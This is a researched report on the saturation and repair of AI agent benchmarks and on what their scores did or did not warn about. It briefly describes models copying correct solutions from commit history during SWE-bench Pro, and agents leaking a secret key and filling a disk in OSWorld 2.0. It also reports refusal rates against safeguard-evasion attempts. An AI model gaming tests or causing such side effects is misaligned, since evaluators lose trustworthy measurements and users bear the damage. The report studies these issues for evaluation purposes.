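OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark after 18 months and urged other developers to do the same. Anthropic kept reporting it but gave it less prominence. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports the 96.0% score in the text but leaves it out of the summary table, which lists three other versions of SWE-bench. Its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 dropped Verified.

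Vals AI, a company that tests models, kept its own SWE-bench Verified leaderboard until September 2026, when it archived the benchmark as saturated. It ran nearly all the models in the same simple scaffold and sorted the results by the reviewers' time estimates.

| Model | All tasks | Under 15 minutes | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 84% | 65% | 26% |
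| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 88% | 75% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 90% | 75% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 93% | 88% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 97% | 95% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | 97% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% |

When scores levelled off in early 2026, the benchmark could still measure progress on longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 failed more than half of the tasks estimated to take one to four hours, and within months other models solved nearly all of them. An evaluator who tracked the longer tasks separately would have had less reason to think that models had reached the limit. But there are only 42 tasks in that group, so each one changes the group's score by 2.4 percentage points.

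By September 2026, seven models from five developers had scored between 95% and 97% on SWE-bench Verified, a range too narrow to rank them by their totals. The benchmark had therefore given a useful signal for between 18 months and two years.

### OSWorld-Verified: repairing the checkers

XLANG Lab had spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld before its release in April 2024, and hundreds more maintaining it. AI developers and other users still reported about 300 problems. A team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them, and XLANG Lab released the corrected version in July 2025.

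Many of the problems had appeared since the original release, because the tasks depended on live websites:

- The car-rental site Budget.com began to require CAPTCHAs, tests meant to keep out automated visitors.
- Speedtest.net, which measures internet connections, removed the data export that one task asked for.
- NBA.com blocked visitors from some places.
- Some booking tasks stopped working as their dates passed or the venues became unavailable.

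XLANG Lab routed some tasks through other internet addresses and replaced some sites, for instance using the ticket seller Ticketek instead of SeatGeek. It lengthened booking periods from four months to eight or more. These repairs will also become outdated, so the team added a label for tasks that outside changes are likely to break.

Other faults were there from the start, and some became visible only because agents found solutions that the designers had not considered. In one task, the agent has to change the background in the code editor VS Code. The designers had marked this impossible because the built-in settings don't allow it, but an agent could do it by installing an extension. In another, the agent has to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, and it could reasonably either change the blank line between them or leave it as it is.

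XLANG Lab mostly changed the checkers, and edited instructions only when it had to, so that scores would stay comparable. For example, the new checkers accept several ways of joining two data files, and a range of shades when a task asks for a colour. This should reduce false fails, but looser checkers can also accept more incorrect work.

Scores from the original and repaired versions are not comparable. Operator's score fell by about 7 points on the repaired version, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose by about 8. XLANG Lab advised developers to compare new results only with other results from the repaired version.

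XLANG Lab also began running developers' agents itself. Its cloud service gives every agent the same hardware and can run 50 copies of the test computer at once, which cuts an evaluation from more than ten hours to minutes. A developer who wants a verified result has to let XLANG Lab publish the agent's code, although the model can remain private. These changes make it harder for developers to report scores from a privately altered copy of the test, which better checkers alone could not prevent.

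Developers' self-reported scores still depend heavily on the setup. OpenAI first reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex on OSWorld-Verified. The score rose to 74.0% once a new setting let the model see screenshots at their original resolution. That setting changed the score more than the benchmark's repairs had changed Operator's or Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

The repair kept OSWorld useful for about another year. When XLANG Lab released the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, the best agent was at 84% of the human baseline, and the lab described the benchmark as far from saturated. In June 2026, R&D World listed Anthropic's recent models between 83.4% and 85.4%, and GPT-5.5 at 78.7%. Scores in this range must differ by about 5 points to be significantly different, so the benchmark could probably still separate GPT-5.5 from the best Claude models but could not rank the Claude models. In July, Anthropic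 instead reported Claude Opus 5's score on the harder OSWorld 2.0.

### WebArena Verified: stricter answers, limited uptake

The third repair came from ServiceNow, a business-software company, with guidance from two of WebArena's creators. In *WebArena Verified*, El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) audited all 812 tasks and kept every one, but clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected faulty checks.

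The biggest change is that agents must answer in a fixed format, stating what kind of operation they performed, whether it succeeded and what data they found. The software converts each answer to a standard form for its type before comparing it with the reference. This replaces both the judge model and the search for a phrase anywhere in a reply. For impossible tasks, the agent has to choose a specific error code, such as "not found" or "permission denied", instead of replying "N/A".

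El hattami and colleagues also describe checking a website's stored data when a task requires changing that data. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026), the released software grades tasks from the agent's reply and a recording of the traffic between the browser and the site. This lets researchers regrade old runs without restarting the websites, but it can also mark successful runs as failures in a new way.

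*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), for example, describes Baya, an agent that sends requests directly to a website's programming interface instead of clicking through pages. Baya can create the forum post that a task asks for and still fail, because it never sends the browser request that the checker looks for. The researchers therefore kept the revised instructions but went back to the original outcome checks for many tasks. This problem will matter more if agents increasingly use code instead of a mouse.

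El hattami and colleagues report that their version reduced false fails by about 11% on the one baseline agent they evaluated. A single agent is weak evidence of how much the repair would change other agents' scores, and the figure does not cover false passes.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported WebArena Verified scores of 67.3% for GPT-5.4, which it called a leading result, and 65.4% for GPT-5.2. The 1.9-point gap is well below the 4 or 5 points needed to separate two totals on 812 tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, the same models scored 75.0% and 47.3%. GPT-5.4 may have improved mainly at desktop work, or better image settings may have helped it there. Many of the WebArena Verified tasks that both models fail may also still have faults. These totals aren't enough to tell which explanations are correct.

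ServiceNow also offers a smaller set of difficult tasks, WebArena Verified Hard, whose size has changed. El hattami and colleagues describe 137 tasks, which would cut the cost of testing by 83%, while ServiceNow's *Hard Subset* lists 258. A score on "Hard" is therefore ambiguous unless the developer gives the number of tasks.

To choose the 258 tasks, ServiceNow estimated each task's difficulty from eight agents' attempts. It usually took at most three tasks from each category, or two from easy categories, and included all 48 tasks that span several websites. Just under half of the chosen tasks have a predicted success rate of 20% or less. These predictions are based on those eight agents, so they will become less useful as agents improve.

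Researchers have adopted the repaired benchmark unevenly. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses it because its results are easier to reproduce. *Web$hell* (2026) also uses it, but covers only 789 tasks because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 could not be downloaded. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) instead uses an older selection of 165 tasks and has people review the results, which revealed a consistent gap between measured and observed performance. Baya combines new instructions with old checks. These are four different tests with nearly the same name, and their scores are not directly comparable.

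### Contamination after the repairs

Correcting a checker does not fix contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen the tasks in training. OpenAI gave contamination as one of its two reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified. ServiceNow excluded tasks that use only the map from its hard subset because of "contamination issues", but kept them in the full set of 812 tasks.

Fixing unfair tests can make memorisation harder to detect. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 passed nearly impossible tasks, but a model can pass a fair task through either skill or memory.

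There is some evidence that the latest jump on SWE-bench, from about 80% to 94%, was not mostly recall. *Section 6*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's improvement remained however strictly Anthropic filtered out tasks it might have memorised. However, Anthropic was analysing its own model, and a filter can miss knowledge that helps a model without appearing word for word in its answer.

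### Did dropping bad tasks bring saturation sooner?

Verification probably restored a little of the signal on SWE-bench. Removing impossible tasks raises every agent's score without making any agent better, so the leading agents start closer to 100%. The screening also removed most of the long tasks, where agents had the most room to improve.

Vals AI's results allow a rough estimate of the second effect. Suppose OpenAI had repaired the long tasks instead of dropping them, so that they still made up 22.2% of the benchmark, and that models did as well on the repaired tasks as on the 45 long tasks it kept. Claude Opus 4.5 would have scored about 71% instead of 76%, leaving more room for improvement during the plateau. Claude Opus 5 would have scored about 96% instead of 97%.

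OSWorld-Verified supports the same conclusion. XLANG Lab repaired the benchmark's tasks without reducing it to an easier subset, and the leading models' scores still converged within a year. Most of that convergence therefore came from better agents, and delaying it would have required harder tasks.

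## Did the harder successors restore it, and for how long?

Harder tasks did separate the leading agents again, but sometimes only for months. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, the main replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then retracted that recommendation five months later. OSWorld 2.0 has held up better since June 2026, because the best agents still fail more than half of its tasks. But developers report its results so differently that it is hard to tell which agent leads.

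### SWE-bench Pro: keeping the answers out of training data

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) was designed to fix two weaknesses of SWE-bench Verified. Models might have seen Verified's solutions in training, and 161 of its 500 tasks required changes to only one or two lines. The researchers, at the AI data company Scale AI, collected 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases and divided them into three sets.

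| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can see the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Private, for later checks |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 start-ups' own code | Private, with public scores |

The open-source projects all use "copyleft" licences, which require people who distribute modified versions of the code to share them on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected AI companies to leave such code out of their training data for legal reasons. This protection is weak, since anyone can download the code and outsiders can't check what a company trained on. The start-ups' code is safer because it was never public.

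The tasks are also larger. Deng and colleagues excluded changes of ten lines or fewer, and the average gold patch changes 107 lines across four files. No project supplies more than 100 tasks, so an agent can't do well just by being good at Django. Human reviewers rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements. The task description names any function or class that the hidden tests call by name, which would have prevented the pylint false fail.

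Agents did much worse on the commercial set in the first tests. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of companies' code, but nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty, and memorised public solutions could explain part of it. The held-out set would allow a fairer check for memorisation because its tasks resemble the public ones.

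Leading models' scores on the public set then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Part of that rise probably came from better test conditions. GPT-5 was released before the benchmark and scored 41.8% in the paper's main test, so the models themselves may have improved by about 39 points rather than 57.

### How SWE-bench Pro lost its endorsement

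In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and encouraged other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro. The next day, an independent reviewer urged them not to. The reviewer had audited 100 random tasks with Claude's help and judged Pro much worse than Verified, mostly because Pro's tests were too lenient.

One task, from the forum software NodeBB, was to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supplied an email address, so they never checked the new feature. Another came from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Its programmers had accidentally made "is not one of" behave like "is one of" and later fixed the mistake, but SWE-bench Pro had copied the tests from before the fix, so correct code would fail.

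A second reviewer audited the whole set and concluded that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because their descriptions were ambiguous or their tests too narrow.

SWE-bench Pro also had a security flaw that let models look up solutions during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its Coding Agent Index in mid-June, after some models had copied the correct solution from a project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code. Keeping solutions out of a model's training data doesn't prevent this.

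Artificial Analysis replaced one component of its index, SWE-bench Pro, with DeepSWE, a benchmark of original coding tasks. The change raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests.

OpenAI published its own audit in July. An automated filter examined the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents that could access the code and run the tests then investigated each flagged task. After several independent passes, a researcher made the final judgment that 200 tasks (27.4%) were broken. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1% of the public tasks) to be broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

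The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. It could also be lower, because the engineers knew that every task they received had been flagged, which may have made them stricter, although they formed a first judgment before seeing the filter's analysis.

### Why 30% broken does not mean a ceiling of 70%

The best model scored 80.3%, passing about 587 of the 731 tasks. It could not have scored much above 70% without passing some broken tasks. By the engineers' count, 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, it must have passed at least 56.

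Some of the broken tasks are too easy to pass. OpenAI found four kinds of fault:

- The tests require details of the code that the description doesn't specify.
- The description leaves out something that the tests check.
- The tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- The description is misleading. In one task from OpenLibrary, a catalogue of books, it asked for one space where the test expected two.

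The engineers identified tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. A model that passed all of those tasks and all the sound ones, but failed every other broken task, would score 75% by the engineers' count and 77% by the agents'. The best score was higher than both, so lenient tests cannot fully explain it. The top-scoring model must also have passed some tasks that OpenAI considered too strict, vague or misleading, whether by making a lucky choice, following the project's conventions, remembering the solution or copying it.

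A score of 80% on SWE-bench Pro could therefore be too high or too low. Removing tasks whose tests reject correct work would raise a good agent's score, and making the tests for other tasks stricter would lower it.

### OSWorld 2.0: jobs that take hours

XLANG Lab and its collaborators made a bigger change to OSWorld. The median task in *OSWORLD 2.0* takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original. Its 108 tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints each. The checker examines the finished work against all of a task's checkpoints, in no fixed order, so an agent can take any route that works.

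In one task, the user wants to submit a reimbursement claim. The agent has to read the company's guide, find the right amounts among receipts, and compare them with emails and bank records. It also has to find the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent is supposed to ask the user, who is simulated by a language model that knows only certain facts about the task.

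The benchmark hosts its own versions of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, which avoids the broken links and blocked visits that made the original OSWorld decay. Two people independently completed each task before it was accepted, and several leading agents attempted it to expose mistakes in the grading. The reviewers looked for false passes as well as false fails. For example, if a task asked for a walking route, a checker that tested only the stops might also accept a driving route.

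Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, completed 20.6% of these tasks, and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. Both could click, type and write code well enough, but agents often forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed instead of asking, or didn't check their work. Completion fell as tasks grew longer, and no model in the comparison by length finished any task that took people more than 163 minutes.

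OSWorld 2.0 also checks for unnecessary damage on some tasks, which the original checkers mostly missed. One agent uploaded a software project but included a secret access key in the files. Another had about 398 megabytes of disk space left and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, filling the disk. These safety checks are separate from the completion score, so an agent can cause such damage and still score high.

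The low scores soon rose. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, a month after the benchmark came out. The *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, now shows the model completing 44.33% of the tasks, more than double the best score in the original paper.

### When 73% means 28%

OSWorld 2.0 reports both *binary completion*, the share of tasks finished in full, and a *partial score*, the average share of checkpoints met, with some checkpoints counting more than others.

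Simular, which builds computer-use agents and helped develop the benchmark, reported a partial-credit score of 73.0% for its agent Sai. Steel.dev notes that Sai completed only 28.25% of the tasks. On the rest, it earned about 62% of the available credit on average. The 73.0% therefore doesn't show that Sai outperformed people, who scored 72.36% on the original OSWorld. Partial completion of a task like the reimbursement claim would also be of little use to someone who needed it submitted correctly.

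The two scores can also rank agents differently. In the benchmark makers' tests, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%), but Opus 4.7 completed more tasks (18.2% against 13.0%). Epoch AI charts completion, while Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because that score separates them better and matches what developers report.

Score names can add to the confusion. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* lists Google's November 2026 results on 30 Android programming tasks, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a "pass rate" of 40.0% and a "completion rate" of 80.9%. The "completion rate" measures how close the agent came to finishing, so it is more like OSWorld 2.0's partial score.

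The table combines results from Steel.dev and the current *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard at Snorkel AI.

| System | Completed | Partial score | Source or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Benchmark makers' run |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI's run |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Developer |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI's run |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
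| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Developer (Meta) |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Developer, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | Developer, offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 69.2% | Developer, offline tasks only, best of three runs |

The leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 twice at the same effort setting, with completion scores 13 points apart and no explanation for the difference. Some tasks and grading changed between the benchmark's June and August releases, so the runs may have used different versions. The 44.33% score doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of 108, so it is either an average of several runs or a score on fewer tasks.

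Developers have changed the test too. Anthropic altered the tasks and grading for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a partial score of 70.2% for Claude Opus 5, using only the tasks that work without internet access. Anthropic had reported 70.6% for Opus 5 under its own conditions, so leaving out the online tasks may not matter much for that model. Fable 5.1's 77.9% is harder to interpret, because there is no score for the unmodified test to show how many points the changes added.

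Neither leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current agents may well do better than 44%. The benchmark has plenty of room for higher scores, but its 108 tasks are too few to detect small differences between agents. Two agents that complete around 40% would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before their total scores alone could show that one was better.

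### Other ways to make the test harder

*WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses four of WebArena's websites but sets 532 more tedious tasks, such as adding up the comments on 40 forum posts. GPT-4o scored 42.8% on WebArena but only 6.8% on WebChoreArena. Models that had scored about the same on WebArena also scored further apart on the new tasks. In one scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 23.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.8% and GPT-5 48.3%.

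The eight students who took the test scored only 50.2%, mainly because they miscounted or overlooked instructions. GPT-5 was already about as good as them overall, and it beat them on the shop-administration tasks by 61.4% to 46.7%. A model that scored higher would be useful to an employer with many such chores, but the score would be better evidence that it can do tedious work carefully than that it is more skilled.

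*WebArena-Pro* expands the number of websites to 20, all self-hosted, and has 300 tasks, some of which require agents to understand audio or video. The best published score is 37.0%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with up to 50 steps. That model dates from early 2026, so its score is weak evidence of how much room the latest agents have to improve on the benchmark.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades the steps an agent takes as well as the result. Its 305 tasks contain 2,814 subgoals, and the agent usually has to finish each one before starting the next. GPT-5.6 Sol reads the full record of the attempt and judges which subgoals the agent completed. Its judgments matched human labels on 94.1% of subgoals, close to the 95.6% agreement between people.

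OSWorld-Pro was nearly saturated when it came out in September 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 77.7%, and the top six models were within 3.3 points of one another, about half the gap needed to tell two models' total scores apart. The scores did separate the leading models from weaker ones, since no model with downloadable weights scored above 55.1%. The records of each model's steps were more informative than the totals. Claude Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal. When a subgoal was impossible, it gave up after about 10 steps on average, while Claude Sonnet 5 continued for about 40.

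For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote 100 new coding tasks. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical solution changes 471 lines. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had a partial score of 67.3% but earned full credit on only 26.6% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7% and 23.4% on the same measures. These two models were too close to rank, but both were clearly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 46.5% and 8.6%.

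DeepSWE's 113 tasks are also original, but by early October four of the same models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored within 0.9 points of one another on it. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, those four were spread over about 35 points. Part of the difference may come from Toptal choosing tasks that leading models found hard, so the wider spread could shrink quickly as developers improve their models.

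### How long did each test last?

In the table, a benchmark's useful life starts at its release (for DeepSWE, at its adoption by Artificial Analysis) and ends when it could no longer rank the leading agents or its main users dropped it.

| Benchmark | Start | Best early score | What happened | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2% | OpenAI dropped it in February 2026, and seven models were within two points by September | 18 to 24 months |
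| OSWorld-Verified | July 2025 | About 61% | The best Claude models were too close to rank by June 2026 | About 12 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | 43.6% | Artificial Analysis and OpenAI rejected it because of its faults | 9 to 10 months |
| DeepSWE | June 2026 | Not given | Four models were within 0.9 points by early October | About 4 months |
| OSWorld 2.0 | June 2026 | 20.6% completed | The best completion score reached 44.3% | At least 5 months |
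| OSWorld-Pro | September 2026 | 77.7% | Six models were within 3.3 points at release | None for ranking the leaders |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | October 2026 | 26.6% full credit | Two models tied for first, clearly ahead of the rest | About 2 months so far |

The table omits WebChoreArena and WebArena-Pro because their published scores don't include the latest models. The useful lifespans it lists are only roughly comparable, because SWE-bench Pro stopped being useful mainly due to its faults, while DeepSWE could no longer rank the leading models even though nobody had shown that its tasks were broken.

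The newer benchmarks seem to be saturating faster, although the two most recent ones still in use could reverse that trend. How long a benchmark lasts depends heavily on its starting scores. The leading agents scored near 78% on OSWorld-Pro when it began, which left much less room for improvement than on OSWorld 2.0. Designers who want a test to last should probably start with tasks that the best agents rarely finish, and use partial scores to show progress in the meantime.

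### Private, refreshed or expert-written tasks?

Keeping tasks private stops developers from deliberately training on them, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. Independent reviewers and OpenAI could examine 731 of SWE-bench Pro's tasks because Scale AI had published them. If the same share of the 858 held-out tasks is broken, about 260 more are faulty, and only people with access can find them.

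Testing can also expose private tasks. ExpertCrowd-SWE keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private, but the evaluators called each commercial model through its developer's interface, which sent the task and parts of the code to the developer's servers. The protection then depends on the developer not keeping that material for training.

Refreshing the tasks reduces the need for secrecy, because a model cannot have memorised solutions newer than its training data. *SWE-rebench* (2025) uses an automated system to collect new tasks from public projects, and its first benchmark had 294 tasks from 169 codebases. Automation makes new tasks easy to collect, but programmers still wrote each task's tests to check one particular fix. SWE-bench Pro's human reviewers missed many faults in such tests, and an automated system would have to catch similar faults in every new batch.

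Refreshing a test also makes progress over time harder to measure. Claude Opus 5 scores 42.7% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, according to Snorkel AI's list, and 52.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to OpenAI. A reader who combined the two versions into one trend could mistake the 9.9-point difference for an improvement in the model. Rerunning a few old models on each new version would solve this but add to the cost.

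Expert-written tasks protect best against bad tests, because the writer can design the grading along with the task. For 35 of the ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks, the task writers also supplied a different correct solution that the checker had to accept, and for 30 they supplied a cheating solution that it had to reject. These checks address both false fails and false passes, while human fixes copied from GitHub cannot address both.

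One drawback of ExpertCrowd-SWE is its small size. Thirty-nine experts contributed, but only 17 had tasks in the final 100. With so few tasks, each score has a margin of error of three to six points. OSWorld-Pro took more than 5,000 hours of human work, though much of that went into labelling agents' steps. The total comes to about 16 hours per task, compared with about five for the original OSWorld.

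Private, expert-written tasks seem the best choice for judging a model before release, as long as an independent group can inspect them. Automatically collected tasks are more useful for checking whether a high score on an older test came from memorization.

### Will good tests become unaffordable?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the cost of useful tests will keep rising as models improve. They describe how well a task separates the leading models with a simple formula:

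usefulness = φ(difficulty − ability) × (1 − exposure)

Here φ is a function that peaks when a task's difficulty matches the ability of the best models. A task that every model solves or every model fails is useless for ranking them. Exposure runs from 0 for a task that developers have never seen to 1 for one that they have fully learned to predict. As models improve, the useful tasks get harder, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing them rises more and more steeply because few experts can do it. If so, tests could become unaffordable once models surpass the people who write them.

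Their evidence comes from micro1, a company that hires professionals to train and evaluate AI. After accounting for field, credentials and experience, people doing the hardest quarter of tasks earned a pay premium 28 percentage points larger than people doing the easiest quarter. This shows that difficult evaluation work costs more, but not that the cost will rise at an increasing rate as models improve.

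Mathematics is a stronger example. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that research mathematicians needed months to write a few hundred problems for the benchmark FrontierMath. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra now scores 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier. Replacement problems would have to be harder and still have answers that people can verify.

Computer work has not reached that point. A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks after studying tutorials and trying the software. They didn't need to know more than the model about accounting or video editing. The tasks are hard because the agent must keep track of many details for a long time, and a person can write such a task without being able to do any single step better than the agent.

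Making tests harder this way has a limit. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* warns that longer or more complicated problems often become ambiguous faster than they become genuinely difficult. For example, SWE-bench Pro's larger tasks needed long lists of requirements, and about 30% were still broken. Better models can help find such faults, as OpenAI's investigating agents did, but someone still has to decide what a fair task would require.

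The cost of running the tests may become a problem sooner than the difficulty of writing them. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task on OSWorld 2.0, or about $7,800 for all 108 tasks. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many tasks, which would cost about $31,000 per run. A large AI developer can easily afford that, but a university group comparing ten models might not be able to.

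Esposito and Zhang also expect companies to spend too little on good tests because most of the benefit goes to others. A company that received a fifth of the value its benchmark created would stop improving the benchmark while another dollar of work could still produce five dollars of public benefit. Companies such as Scale AI, Toptal and NVIDIA have paid for new tests anyway, but they may have commercial reasons to choose particular tasks.

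As a remedy, Esposito and Zhang propose a changing pool of secret tasks, with public rules for how experts write and check them, independent management and long-term public funding. Independent management is especially important because outsiders cannot find faults in secret tasks themselves. OpenAI had five engineers review each suspicious task in SWE-bench Pro. Reviewing every task in the pool this way would add to the cost, but finding the faults after developers have relied on the scores is more expensive.

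## Did the scores give early warning of anything?

Between 2024 and 2026, the scores gave the public a real warning that agents were quickly getting better at computer work, but they did not show when any particular danger would arrive. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have added a safeguard because a model reached a certain score on WebArena, OSWorld or SWE-bench.

### Running out of low scores

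A rule-out test can support a claim that a model lacks a skill only while the model fails the test. Anthropic's hard subset of SWE-bench Verified served this purpose for about a year. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored below the subset's 50% threshold. In Vals AI's later tests, Claude Opus 5 solved 90% of the one-to-four-hour tasks that make up nearly all of the subset.

The reassurance was probably correct while it lasted. METR has since studied whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. So there is no clear sign that Sonnet 4.5 was already transforming the company's research when it fell short of the line.

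In a system card, Anthropic described its more direct tests, the AI research evaluations, as all close to saturation too. It also reported that the typical power user on its staff thought the model had doubled their productivity.

With few low scores left to cite, Anthropic turned to other kinds of evidence. Its February 2026 risk report relied substantially on unpublished material, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The material included internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the model. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked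 the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

Faulty tests can also give false reassurance. When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, it warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are a developer's arguments that a model is safe enough to use. A developer that wants to release a model has little reason to look for test errors that make the model seem weak.

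### Lines that nobody had to act on

Anthropic's 50% threshold was the clearest case of a developer tying a safety decision to a score on one of these benchmarks, but the company had taken the main precaution before any model was known to have crossed the threshold. OpenAI abolished its Medium rating without ever publishing a SWE-bench score that would trigger that rating.

Because Anthropic took precautions without waiting for a score, nobody has seen one of these triggers work. This isn't evidence that Anthropic acted badly, since taking precautions early is better than waiting.

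Cybersecurity provides a better example. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for its hacking ability, citing cyber benchmarks and expert assessments. It initially released the model to a limited set of organisations and trained it to refuse more requests for disallowed help. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company applies a stricter limit to accounts it considers higher risk.

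Developers can get an idea of what to restrict from a hacking test, but not from a high OSWorld score, because customers pay for the abilities it measures, such as filling in forms and editing spreadsheets. Even if a developer had set a firm OSWorld threshold, it would have been hard to say which safeguard should apply when a model reached it.

### The trend flattened at the wrong time

Anyone who had extended the trend in the early scores and expected agents to take on much longer jobs, such as building a compiler, would have been right about the direction of progress.

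The timing was much less reliable. SWE-bench scores in 2025 were below the *AI 2027* forecast. In August, the forum commenter tdko pointed out that GPT-5 was 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 25 minutes, and considered this strong evidence against the scenario's faster-than-exponential growth. SWE-bench Verified scores stayed near 80% from November 2025 to February 2026.

METR now estimates that Anthropic began improving its models about twice as fast in October 2025. Scores on SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, were flat for the first months after that. By November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that events were several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) A forecaster who had relied on SWE-bench to estimate how much time was left would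 have been falsely reassured.

### METR's time horizons hit a limit too

METR's time horizons were supposed to avoid the problem of a fixed maximum score. METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The agent's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. The tasks range from seconds to many hours, so one scale can cover very different models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) compares GPT-2, which could do tasks that take people about two seconds, with GPT-5, which could do tasks that take them about three hours.

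METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon was growing exponentially, with a similar pattern on SWE-bench Verified. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach a month of human work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Progress has since been faster than that trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites a METR estimate that the horizon for software work has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024.

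But the suite has few long tasks. Of its original 170 tasks, 66 take people one to 30 seconds, and only seven come from a set of AI research tasks that take at least eight hours, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The other 97 range from about a minute to 30 hours. The suite later had about 230 tasks, but still none longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026).

Once an agent can do many of the longest tasks, its time horizon becomes very uncertain, because there are too few failures to show where its ability ends. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves to the data also lowers recent estimates by up to 35%.

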